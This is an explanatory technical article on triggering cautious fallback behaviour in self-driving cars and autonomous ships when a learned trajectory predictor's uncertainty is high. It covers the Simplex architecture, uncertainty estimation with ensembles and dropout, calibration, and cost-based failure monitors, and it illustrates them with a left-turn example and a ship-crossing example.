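# Using Predicted Uncertainty to Trigger Fallback in Learned Collision Avoidance for Cars and Ships

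## How forecasts guide collision avoidance, and where a fallback comes in

A self-driving car or autonomous ship avoids collisions by forecasting where other road users or vessels will be and choosing a path that stays clear of them. It needs a forecast because the others keep moving while it manoeuvres. The forecast covers the next few seconds for a car and the next several minutes for a ship, and it often comes from a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Such networks can be accurate most of the time and still occasionally fail badly, and nobody can list in advance all the situations in which they will fail.

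One safeguard is to compute an *uncertainty score* while the vehicle is under way. This score should rise when the forecast is less trustworthy. If it gets too high, the vehicle stops relying on the forecast and switches to a *fallback*, a more cautious behaviour such as waiting, slowing down or leaving more room. The rule for when to switch is called the *gate*.

### From sensors to steering

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical chain of modules in a self-driving car. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and satellite positioning supply raw data, and a localisation step works out where the car is on its map. Perception then detects and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and velocities. It includes tracking, which links detections from one moment to the next to give each object a history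 of motion. The *predictor* uses these histories to forecast each object's path several seconds ahead, a span called the *horizon*. The *planner* uses the forecasts to choose the car's own path, and the control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle then repeats with fresh data, so a bad forecast may last only a fraction of a second, which is harmless unless the car has committed to a manoeuvre in the meantime.

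Machine learning is now common in the middle of this chain. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) find it in object detection, tracking and prediction. They report that prediction widely uses learned models that output several possible futures for a group of interacting road users. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) is a research example. Its predictor, Trajectron++, is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over another road user's motion. The planner samples candidate paths and scores them with a cost function. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short future path under constraints and carries out only the first step.

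Other drivers react to what the car does, which complicates forecasting first and planning second. Ullrich and colleagues note that a car behaves more aggressively when its forecasts account for its own plan, and more passively when they don't.

Some newer cars don't use separate modules. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced everything from camera to steering with one network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its model end to end but keeps explicit intermediate results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that predicts other road users' behaviour and also generates the taxi's own trajectories. A fallback triggered by forecast uncertainty requires a forecast like this. If a network doesn't produce one, the closest substitute is to score the path it proposes.

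Ships follow a similar cycle. In *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), perception and behaviour prediction feed an evaluation of whether the encounter poses a risk of collision. The next step is an avoidance decision, such as a change of course or speed, which guidance and control carry out.

Much of the data for ship forecasts comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that automatically broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed to other ships and to stations on shore (U.S. Coast Guard, *Automatic Identification System*, 2015). *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a neural network trained on archived AIS messages, with each ship's track resampled to one position every two minutes. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 740 metres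 in that time. AIS is compulsory for passenger ships, for ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic ones. Small commercial vessels and cruising yachts need not carry it, according to the RYA's *Automatic identification system (AIS)*, so a forecast built on AIS alone will leave out any that have no transponder.

### A turning car and a crossing ship

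Two invented situations will serve as running examples.

In the road example, traffic keeps to the right and a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across the oncoming lane. It needs three seconds to cross. An oncoming car is 45 metres from the point where the two paths cross, travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The predictor forecasts that the oncoming driver will brake and turn off into a side road, so the planner starts the turn. But the driver carries straight on and reaches the crossing point just as the self-driving car is leaving it, so at best somebody has to brake very hard.

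The COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, are the traffic rules for ships. They date from the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972), which came into force in 1977. *COLREG*, a page by the IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, lists 41 rules on subjects including steering and sailing, lights, and sound signals. When two power-driven ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way.

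For example, an autonomous cargo ship must give way to a vessel approaching from starboard. Most vessels recorded in these waters turn off towards a harbour before they reach the cargo ship's track. A predictor trained on those records forecasts the same turn, so the planner finds no conflict and the cargo ship holds its course. But the other vessel does not turn. The forecast takes several minutes to correct, and the cargo ship, which should have changed course early and obviously, now has to do so late and at close range. By then, the other crew may have started a manoeuvre of their own. If the two manoeuvres conflict, or the cargo ship responds too slowly to its rudder, the ships collide.

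### Wrong forecasts and dangerous ones

Researchers usually grade predictors by displacement error, the straight-line distance between where the predictor placed an object and where the object really was. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances over the horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. With $\hat p_t$ for the forecast position at step $t$, $p_t$ for the true one and $T$ steps in all:

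$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert$$

Suppose that in the left-turn example the predictor forecasts that the oncoming car will brake steadily at 3 metres per second squared, but the car keeps its speed.

| Time | Forecast distance from crossing point | Actual distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 31.5 m | 30 m | 1.5 m |
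| 2 s | 21 m | 15 m | 6 m |
| 3 s | 13.5 m | 0 m | 13.5 m |

The ADE is (1.5 + 6 + 13.5) / 3 = 7 metres, and the FDE is 13.5 metres.

Swapping the two middle columns gives a case where the predictor forecasts constant speed but the driver brakes. Every error stays the same, and so do the ADE and FDE, but the only consequence is that the self-driving car waits when it could have used the gap. Displacement error measures how far apart the two positions are, not which of them was the dangerous one. Similarly, at sea, if the predictor forecasts that the crossing vessel will hold its course but the vessel turns away, the cargo ship has made an unnecessary detour.

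A *harmful misprediction* is a forecast error that would lead the planner to take a dangerous action. An error of twenty metres in the predicted position of a lorry driving away from the junction may not affect the planner's action, but being one metre off for a pedestrian at the kerb can determine whether the car brakes.

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this gap in practice. Its preliminary study of 9,059 real-world scenarios found only a weak relationship between predictors' ADE and how well the vehicle then drove. The paper attributes this partly to the difference between simple and complex scenes. On a motorway, accurately extrapolating the present motion is enough, but at an intersection the planner needs predictions that cover every plausible manoeuvre.

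In the left-turn example, a model that predicted two futures, one where the oncoming car brakes and one where it drives on, would have given the planner good reason to wait. Its two ADEs are 7 metres and 0, so it scores 3.5 metres if they are averaged and 0 if only the best counts. Many studies report the best. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) averages over 20 forecasts instead, because a lucky sample can make a model look better than it is when nobody on the road knows which forecast will turn out to be good. That objection is fair, but averaging penalises a model for including the alternative that would have kept the car safe.

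Averages over a whole dataset also hide rare large failures. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) therefore adds the percentage of forecasts whose ADE or FDE exceeds a set limit. This is closer to what a gate should catch, but the study set its own limit as a practical tolerance, and a forecast beyond it may still be harmless.

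### The Simplex architecture

Long before neural networks drove cars, engineers were pairing a capable component they could not fully verify with a simpler one they could. The standard form is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They wanted to solve a problem with upgrades, as factories and armed forces were keeping outdated control software because a bug in its replacement could halt production or cause an accident.

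The usual protection, running copies of a program on several computers and going with the majority, did not make upgrades safe. If engineers upgrade one copy out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two, a bug in the new version can control the system. Sha and colleagues proposed letting the versions produce different outputs, as long as each met the same safety requirements, and keeping a trusted safety controller ready to take over. They demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless a motor keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software. By their account, the changes could improve the balancing but never worsen it.

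Sha later explained the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using the example of a system that sorts a list. The system has a fast program that no one has managed to verify and a slow, verified one. It runs the fast program first and checks that the result is in order, which is easy. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the list is always sorted even when the fast program fails.

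Vehicles are harder, because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is correct. The system instead checks where the command would lead. It rejects any command that might take the vehicle out of the region in which the simple controller can still recover, and accepts the rest. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which backs up its elaborate normal flight controller with a second one derived from the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can stabilise.

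Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write the scheme down for a delivery robot on a pavement two metres wide. The high-performance controller $C_p$ is a neural network and comes with no guarantees. The high-assurance controller $C_a$ is a simple geometric path-follower. A decision module gives $C_p$ control only while two conditions both hold, and gives it to $C_a$ the rest of the time:

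$$x' \in \mathcal{X}_S, \qquad t - t_{HA} \ge T_d$$

Here $t$ is the present time and $x'$ is the state the robot would be in one step later if it followed the network's command. $\mathcal X_S$ is the set of states from which the path-follower can bring the robot back without letting it stray more than a metre from its path. The second condition limits when the network can regain control. After a switch at time $t_{HA}$, the path-follower keeps control for at least a *dwell time* $T_d$. Without this condition, the system could switch rapidly between the controllers, which can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

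### Uncertainty as the trigger

An uncertainty-triggered gate is a Simplex decision module with a different test. The planner that uses the learned forecast plays the role of $C_p$, and the fallback plays the role of $C_a$. A *runtime monitor*, a component that tracks the system while it operates, computes the uncertainty score $u$. In its simplest form, the gate lets the planner use the forecast while $u$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$ and switches to the fallback when $u$ rises above it. In the left turn, the fallback could be to stay behind the line until the oncoming car has passed. For the cargo ship, it could be to give way early, as though the other vessel were certain to hold its course.

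In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two Simplex systems around neural networks. One switched a pendulum's controller according to the pendulum's stability region, and the other limited a small rover according to its distance from obstacles. They list uncertainty estimation among other possible triggers but leave it to future work.

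A production car already uses something similar. NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network alongside a classical driving stack. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said in January 2026 that an evaluator hands control to the classical stack when it is "not very confident", according to the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). He did not say how the evaluator measures confidence. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a different kind of backstop, a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and steps in when the trajectory itself breaks one of them or risks a collision.

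*Centaur* (2025) tested several uncertainty measures as triggers for a fallback in an end-to-end driving model. The fallback noticeably lowered the overall driving score with every measure. One measure detected 62.8% of failures, more than any other, but it also triggered the fallback most often. As a result, its driving score was lower than that of another measure that detected fewer failures.

Switching to an uncertainty test also gives up some of the assurance that Simplex offers. The original decision module does not rely on the untrusted controller, whereas an uncertainty score usually comes from the same kind of learned model whose errors it is supposed to flag. The score also doesn't indicate whether the fallback can still work. If it jumps when the self-driving car is already halfway across the oncoming lane, stopping is about the worst option, though it was the safe one two seconds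 earlier. A Simplex module would have checked before the car moved off that the trusted controller could still get it out of the lane, and a gate based only on uncertainty needs a similar check.

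## What a predictor's uncertainty estimate measures

A gate can only be as good as the uncertainty score it compares with its threshold. Most scores come from the predictor itself and often mix two kinds of uncertainty that call for different responses. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is uncertainty about what others will do that would remain even with more training data of the same kind. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of relevant training data.

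### A familiar driver and an unfamiliar vehicle

*Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2024) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a vehicle that is equally likely to turn left or right at a T-junction. Suppose the training data contain thousands of ordinary cars at similar junctions, and half the cars turned each way. A forecast of 50% left and 50% right is then correct, and another thousand recordings would only confirm it. The planner can use the forecast as it stands, either by waiting a second or two until the car's movement shows which way it is going or by choosing a path clear of both turns.

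Now suppose a tractor towing a long trailer reaches the same junction, and the training data contain nothing like it. The tractor swings right to make room for the trailer before turning left. In the training data, vehicles that moved right went on to turn right, so the model forecasts a right turn with 95% probability. No relevant data support either the path or the probability. Planning for every path in the forecast may not help, because the wide left turn may not be among them. Waiting for the next forecast doesn't help much either, because it will come from the same model. Instead of relying on the model, the planner should use something that holds for any vehicle, such as how far it could physically travel in the next few seconds.

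The kind of uncertainty in a given case also depends on the predictor's inputs. If the predictor receives only positions and speeds, whether a car will turn left or right stays uncertain no matter how many cars the developers record. Adding the indicator lights to the inputs could remove most of that uncertainty.

### Estimates from a single network

The simplest estimate is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Instead of one position, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train such a network by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for a true position $y$ is, apart from a constant,

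$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The left-hand term penalises a large variance, and the right-hand term penalises a variance that is small compared with the error. If the forecast is 2 metres off, the loss is 2.0 for a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 metre, 1.19 for 2 metres and 1.51 for 4 metres. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the error. The error isn't known when the network makes its forecast, so over many examples the network learns a variance that matches the typical squared error in similar-looking scenes.

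A position on the road has two coordinates, so the full output is two means and a covariance matrix, which together describe an ellipse. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, instead use a network that outputs Gaussians for a car's acceleration and turning rate, then run random samples from these through equations of vehicle motion. The resulting possible positions spread out over the five-second horizon. A plain Gaussian output adds almost no computation, since it needs only a few more numbers from the same pass through the network.

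Quantile regression does without the bell curve and trains the network to output the edges of an interval. For a 90% interval, it outputs one value that the true position should fall below 5% of the time and another that it should fall below 95% of the time. The method relies on a lopsided penalty, which *Uncertainty Intervals for Graph-based Spatio-Temporal Traffic Prediction* (2020) defines for a quantile $q$ and an error $e$ (the true value minus the forecast):

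$$\rho_q(e) = \bigl(q - \mathbb{1}[e \le 0]\bigr)\,e$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[e \le 0]$ equals 1 when the forecast is too high and 0 when it is too low. With $q = 0.95$, the loss is 0.95 for a forecast 1 metre too low but only 0.05 for a forecast 1 metre too high. The average loss is lowest when 95% of true positions lie below the forecast.

*Edge-Assisted ML-Aided Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Collision Avoidance at Urban Intersections* (2024) uses a low and a high quantile in this way to bracket each vehicle's future locations. *Quantile Surfaces* (2020) extends the method to two-dimensional positions and applies it to cyclists up to 2.5 seconds ahead. The collision-warning system in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) also adjusts its intervals using held-out examples, a form of conformal prediction. Quantile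 regression again needs only one pass.

A Gaussian and an interval both describe the T-junction poorly. The Gaussian puts its mean straight ahead, where no car goes, and the interval includes the empty ground between the two turns. Multi-path predictors avoid this by outputting several paths with a probability for each. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) presents one that also gives a spread around every point of every path. A common uncertainty score is the entropy of the path probabilities $p_k$, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is 0.69 for a 50/50 forecast and 0.20 for a 95/5 one.

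The driver at the T-junction therefore gets a high uncertainty score and the tractor a low one, even though the forecast for the tractor is less reliable. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the paths the network predicted, so a manoeuvre it did not predict gets no probability. Gaussian and quantile outputs have a similar weakness. The network learns its variance from the same data as its mean, so both are unreliable in an unfamiliar scene. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, most current trajectory predictors model only aleatoric uncertainty.

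### Dropout and ensembles

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, developers usually compare forecasts from several models that fit the training data about equally well. The forecasts should be similar where relevant data are plentiful, but they can differ where data are scarce because nothing in training forces them to match.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by using one trained network as if it were several. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally disable it afterward, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The vehicle passes the same input through the network several times, with different units off each time, and measures how much the forecasts vary.

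A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five. Each starts from different random weights and sees the same training data in a different order. If model $m$ of $M$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 \; + \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

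The models' average predicted variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Chugh and Dorn add the same two terms, as covariance matrices, for both dropout and ensembles.

Suppose five models forecast where the oncoming car in the left-turn road example will be in three seconds. Position zero is 13.5 metres short of the crossing point, and positive numbers are closer to the crossing point. Each forecast has a variance of 0.25 square metres.

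| The five means (m) | Average variance (m²) | Variance of the means (m²) | Total (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Each model is equally precise in both rows, so only a comparison between models shows that the forecasts in the lower row depend heavily on which network produced them.

Variance suits forecasts with a single peak, but for forecasts with several possible paths, Distelzweig and colleagues use entropy. They take the entropy of the averaged forecast as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual models as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. Suppose all five models give 60% left and 40% right. The total is 0.67, and all of it is aleatoric. If three models give 100% left and two give 100% right, the averaged forecast and the total are the same, but all of the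 uncertainty is epistemic because each model has an entropy of zero.

In theory, the planner could wait when aleatoric uncertainty is high and distrust the model when epistemic uncertainty is high. In practice, the two estimates are harder to separate, and Marvi and colleagues cite research that found a strong correlation between them. Their method, evidential learning, trains one network to output a distribution over possible Gaussians, which avoids repeated passes. Its epistemic estimate is the aleatoric estimate divided by $\nu$, another output that represents the weight of evidence, so the two estimates rise and fall together unless $\nu$ changes.

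An ensemble of five models needs roughly five times the memory and computation of one, so avoiding repeated passes matters. Dropout stores only one model but still runs it several times. Shao, Li and Wang (2023), in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, timed five dropout passes and a five-model ensemble on a desktop graphics card. Each method took about 37 milliseconds per frame, but the dropout model had 0.5 million parameters and the ensemble had 2.5 million.

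Those are small networks, and *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) describes ensembles as difficult to fit on vehicles with limited computing resources. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest training one network to imitate the ensemble, or varying only the final layer. Ensembles also take longer to train. For a network that simulates car crashes, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports 2.6 hours for a dropout model, and about an hour for each of ten ensemble members on a more powerful graphics card.

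### When all five models are wrong together

Suppose the five models in the upper row of the table learned from recordings in which nearly every oncoming car braked and turned off at this junction. They predict that this car will do the same and be about 13.4 metres short of the crossing point after three seconds. The total variance is 0.27 square metres, a standard deviation of 0.52 metres. This score is as low as it would be for an accurate forecast, so the planner starts the turn. But the driver carries straight on and is at the crossing point after three seconds, so the forecast is wrong by about 26 standard deviations.

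An ensemble estimates uncertainty from how much its models disagree, but models with the same inputs, design and training data can easily make the same mistake. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. Networks built from piecewise-linear units can only continue in straight lines beyond their training data, so they all miss a pattern that curves there. In the paper's tests on a wave-like mathematical function, ensembles made wrong predictions with low uncertainty far from the training data. Traffic is a different problem, but a driver who curves away from the usual path in a way the training data doesn't cover poses the same difficulty.

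Ensembles detect some unfamiliar scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues ran an ensemble of three different predictors on nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, after corrupting it in four ways. They reversed the target vehicle's recorded history, shuffled it, blanked half the history of every vehicle, or deleted three-quarters of the lanes on the map. In every condition except the blanked history, the median epistemic uncertainty was higher than the upper quartile for the original scenes. A threshold at that quartile would therefore flag at least half the corrupted scenes in those three conditions, but also a quarter of the original ones.

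These corruptions imitate faulty perception rather than unusual vehicles such as a tractor with a trailer, and some are crude enough that a simple check on the input might catch them. Still, the result suggests that agreement among the models is only weak evidence that a forecast is right, although disagreement is a good reason to distrust it. Combining different designs helps somewhat. In the same experiments, the mixed ensemble performed better on corrupted scenes than ensembles of three copies of one design.

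### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its 90% regions contain the true position 90% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. To test this, researchers run the predictor on recordings that were not used to train it and count how often the true position falls inside the region. In one dimension, about 95% of true values should fall within two standard deviations of the mean. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* also reports the width of this band, because a wide enough band would contain every true value.

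For positions on a plane, the count uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the true position $X$ is from the mean in units of the predicted spread:

$$d^2 = (X-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the predicted covariance matrix. If the Gaussian is right, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. About 39% of true positions then lie within one standard deviation, 86% within two and 99% within three. The 39% is lower than the 68% for one dimension because the forecast has to be close in both directions at once.

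Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) ran this test on pedestrian predictors in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* and found that some were badly overconfident. On one small dataset, the recent model DSTIGCN produced ellipses that should have contained 99% of true positions but contained about 62%.

In practice, a network may predict uncertainty ellipses that are too small or too large. Some researchers blame the usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood, because one part of it rewards small ellipses and another rewards large ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that the true distribution gets the best expected score under this loss, so the loss is sound in principle. But a network trained on limited data can fit its training examples more closely than new ones, and the variance it learns is then too small for the new ones.

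Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues replaced the loss with one that pushes the distribution of $d^2$ towards the chi-squared curve and separately penalises errors in the mean. They retrained four predictors on each of four pedestrian scenes, which gave 16 comparisons. They measured miscalibration as the average gap between the expected and observed shares over 100 confidence levels, and this gap shrank in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

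They then placed a simulated robot in the recorded crowds and let an MPC planner steer it to a goal, using the ellipses to decide how much room to leave. With the recalibrated predictors, the share of runs that reached the goal rose in 10 of the 16 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 1. The largest gain was from 71% to 85%. The robot's path became longer in 15 of the 16, usually by less than 10%. Most of the drops in success were 2 to 4 percentage points, which is only a few runs in scenes with 44 to 108 scenarios each, so small changes in either direction are weak evidence.

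The effect of calibration is clearest for DSTIGCN on the small dataset. After retraining, its 99% ellipses contained about 95% of true positions, but its average displacement error (ADE) rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, which the paper attributes to overfitting. The robot's success rate still rose from 80% to 91%, though it travelled 30% further and took about twice as long. For this planner, less accurate forecasts with better-calibrated uncertainty were safer, but much of the added safety came from the robot keeping its distance.

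Calibration measured on familiar data doesn't carry over to unfamiliar data. Compared with training and testing on the same scene, training DSTIGCN on three scenes and testing it on the fourth raised the average calibration gap from 6 to 15 percentage points for the recalibrated version and from 11 to 20 for the original. The predicted probabilities are therefore least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where a gate matters most.

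Long horizons are a problem too. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), the probabilistic scores of two learned predictors became clearly worse between 3 and 8 seconds ahead. By then, their forecast positions were hardly more accurate than constant-velocity forecasts. A score averaged over the whole horizon could hide this decline.

A calibrated predictor can also be useless to a gate. A predictor that draws the same large ellipse around every forecast, sized so that 90% of true positions fall inside, passes the calibration test at that level over the whole dataset. But its uncertainty score never changes, so no threshold can separate good forecasts from bad ones. Chugh and Dorn's results for German motorways show a milder version of this problem. After a conformal correction, their 95% regions contained between 95% and 96% of true positions,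 but the correlation between predicted uncertainty and ADE was only 0.34 with dropout and 0.33 with an ensemble.

### Telling good forecasts from bad ones

A gate needs a score that ranks forecasts by how likely they are to fail. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of such scores. They extended a predictor so that it first classified a road user's manoeuvre as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping, and then forecast a path for that manoeuvre. They trained an ensemble of five of these predictors on drone recordings of a Chinese intersection with traffic lights.

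For the manoeuvres, the uncertainty scores were compared by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong classification had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The ensemble's total entropy reached 0.911, but its epistemic part alone reached only 0.864. The highest AUROC, 0.918, came from the simplest uncertainty score, which was one minus the probability of the most likely manoeuvre, averaged over the models. Single models reached about 0.86 to 0.87.

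For the paths, Shao, Xu and colleagues discarded forecasts in order of uncertainty and tracked the average error of the rest. On a scale where 0 is random discarding and 1 is discarding the worst forecasts first, disagreement between models scored 0.79, and the spread between manoeuvres scored 0.68. They concluded that model uncertainty was the better signal here. However, they computed the disagreement using the manoeuvre the road user later made, which would not be available to a moving vehicle, so the advantage of this signal could be smaller on the road.

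They also tested the ensemble at intersections in Bulgaria and the United States without retraining it. Average epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.068 to 0.100 in Bulgaria and 0.148 in the US, as it should in unfamiliar places. But aleatoric uncertainty fell enough in Bulgaria to lower the total from 0.318 to 0.299. A monitor using only the total would have rated the Bulgarian intersection as slightly easier than the familiar one. The ranking of wrong manoeuvres was as good in Bulgaria as in China, at 0.914, but dropped to 0.792 in the US.

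The scores also helped more with some predictors than with others. On nuScenes, the discarding test gave between 0.68 and 0.92 for Trajectron++ but only between 0.23 and 0.39 for another predictor, PGP. PGP draws many sample paths and merges similar ones into clusters, which may change the spread for reasons unrelated to the forecast's reliability. The paper concludes that uncertainty is promising for failure detection "but should be used with caution".

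Later work supports this caution. Distelzweig and colleagues measured the correlation between uncertainty and displacement error on nuScenes for three predictors, each run as a single model, with dropout and as an ensemble. They measured each forecast's error on the best of its five paths. The correlation between total uncertainty and error ranged from 0.15 for a single model to 0.39 for an ensemble, and a correlation of 0.39 explains only about 15% of the variation in error. Ensembles did better than dropout, which did better than single models. The correlation fell further in most of the corrupted scenes. Epistemic uncertainty could therefore often show that a scene was unusual even when total uncertainty was a poor guide to forecast error.

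A more direct approach is to train a second network to estimate the first one's error. Shao, Li and Wang trained a small network on how far past forecasts had missed, using the predictor's internal features and forecast path as inputs. In the discarding test, using ADE, it scored 0.919 at the Chinese intersection, against 0.893 for a five-model ensemble and 0.869 for dropout. It ran in under 11 milliseconds per frame, less than a third of the ensemble's time. But it too learns from recorded traffic and loses much of its ability in a new place. In Bulgaria its score fell to 0.763, and the ensemble's fell to 0.737.

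Nearly all these tests evaluate an uncertainty score against displacement error or wrong manoeuvre labels, so even a perfect result would not show that the score can identify harmful mispredictions.

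## Which signals should trigger the change, and how strong the response should be

Switching to a fallback when uncertainty is high makes sense only if a high score means the forecast is probably bad, a bad forecast leads to a dangerous plan, and the fallback is better than carrying on.

### Testing the three premises

The first premise is only partly true. In tests by Shao, Xu and colleagues and by Distelzweig and colleagues, uncertainty predicted some forecast errors well and others poorly.

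The second premise would fail even if the score predicted displacement error perfectly. If a car ahead pulls away faster than predicted and is 60 metres ahead after three seconds instead of 40, the forecast is off by 20 metres, but the plan is as safe as before. If a pedestrian predicted to stand still at the kerb steps into the road just as the self-driving car is about to pass, the forecast is off by only about one metre, but the car will hit them unless it brakes or swerves.

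A gate based on forecast spread could easily get both cases wrong, slowing the vehicle for the departing car and letting it drive on past the pedestrian. It is hard to predict how strongly a driver will accelerate, so the forecast for the departing car is wide. Most people standing at a kerb are still there a second later, so the forecast for the pedestrian is narrow.

The third premise depends on the fallback. In *Centaur*, the fallback replaced the planned path with the most similar of 20 paths that scored well on average. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to between 99.1 and 99.7 out of 100, depending on the uncertainty measure, but the score for progress along the route fell from 86.5 to between 8.2 and 13.2. A car that loses most of its progress to gain about one point of collision avoidance isn't much use, although a better fallback or a less sensitive gate might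 reduce progress less.

### Four kinds of trigger

The table compares four signals that a gate could use, with the responses one would expect in the two examples.

| Trigger | What it measures | Departing car | Pedestrian at the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the forecast | How much the predicted futures differ | Probable false alarm | Probable missed risk |
| Unfamiliar input | How unlike the training data the scene is | No alarm if the scene is ordinary | No alarm if the scene is ordinary |
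| Likely harm to the current plan | Whether forecast errors make the plan worse | No alarm | Alarm once the pedestrian moves |
| Direct score of the planned path | How dangerous the path itself looks | No alarm | Alarm if the score allows for a step into the road |

The spread of the forecast and the unfamiliarity of the scene don't depend on where the vehicle is going, so neither can show whether a prediction error matters. Unfamiliarity is still useful for cases like the tractor with a long trailer, where the predictor is confident but wrong.

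### Passing forecast errors through to the planning cost

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that reacts to a forecast error only if the error makes the vehicle's situation worse. In the paper's example, the predictor expects a neighbouring car to stay in its lane. The monitor should raise an alarm if that car turns into the self-driving car's lane, but not if it turns away, even though the forecast is just as wrong.

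The monitor relies on the planner's cost function, which gives worse outcomes a higher number. In the experiments, the cost is a weighted sum of seven terms. They cover time to collision, distance to other road users, distance to the goal, distance from the reference path, speeding, discomfort and driving against the direction of the lane. The monitor then works as follows:

1. The predictor samples $M$ possible futures for each road user, and the planner computes what its plan would cost in each of them at every future time step.
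2. As time passes, the vehicle observes where everyone actually is and computes the observed cost $c^\star$ with the same formula.
3. The monitor sorts the predicted costs for that time step from lowest to highest, $\hat c_{(1)} \le \dots \le \hat c_{(M)}$, and raises an alarm if

$$c^\star \ge \hat c_{(M-n)}$$

With $n = 0$, the observed cost must be at least as high as every predicted cost for the monitor to trigger. A larger $n$ makes the monitor more sensitive. The planner has already computed the predicted costs, so the monitor adds less than 0.1 milliseconds of computation.

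In the left-turn example, the predictor expects the oncoming car to brake. One second into the turn, that car is 30 metres from the crossing point, only 1.5 metres closer than predicted, but it is still travelling at 15 metres per second instead of 12. At that speed, it will arrive in 2.0 seconds rather than 2.6, and the self-driving car needs another 2 seconds to get clear. If the oncoming car braked in all the sampled futures, the observed cost is higher than any of the predicted ones, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the predictor had expected constant speed and the driver had braked, the car would arrive in 2.6 seconds instead of the predicted 2.0, the cost would be lower than predicted, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

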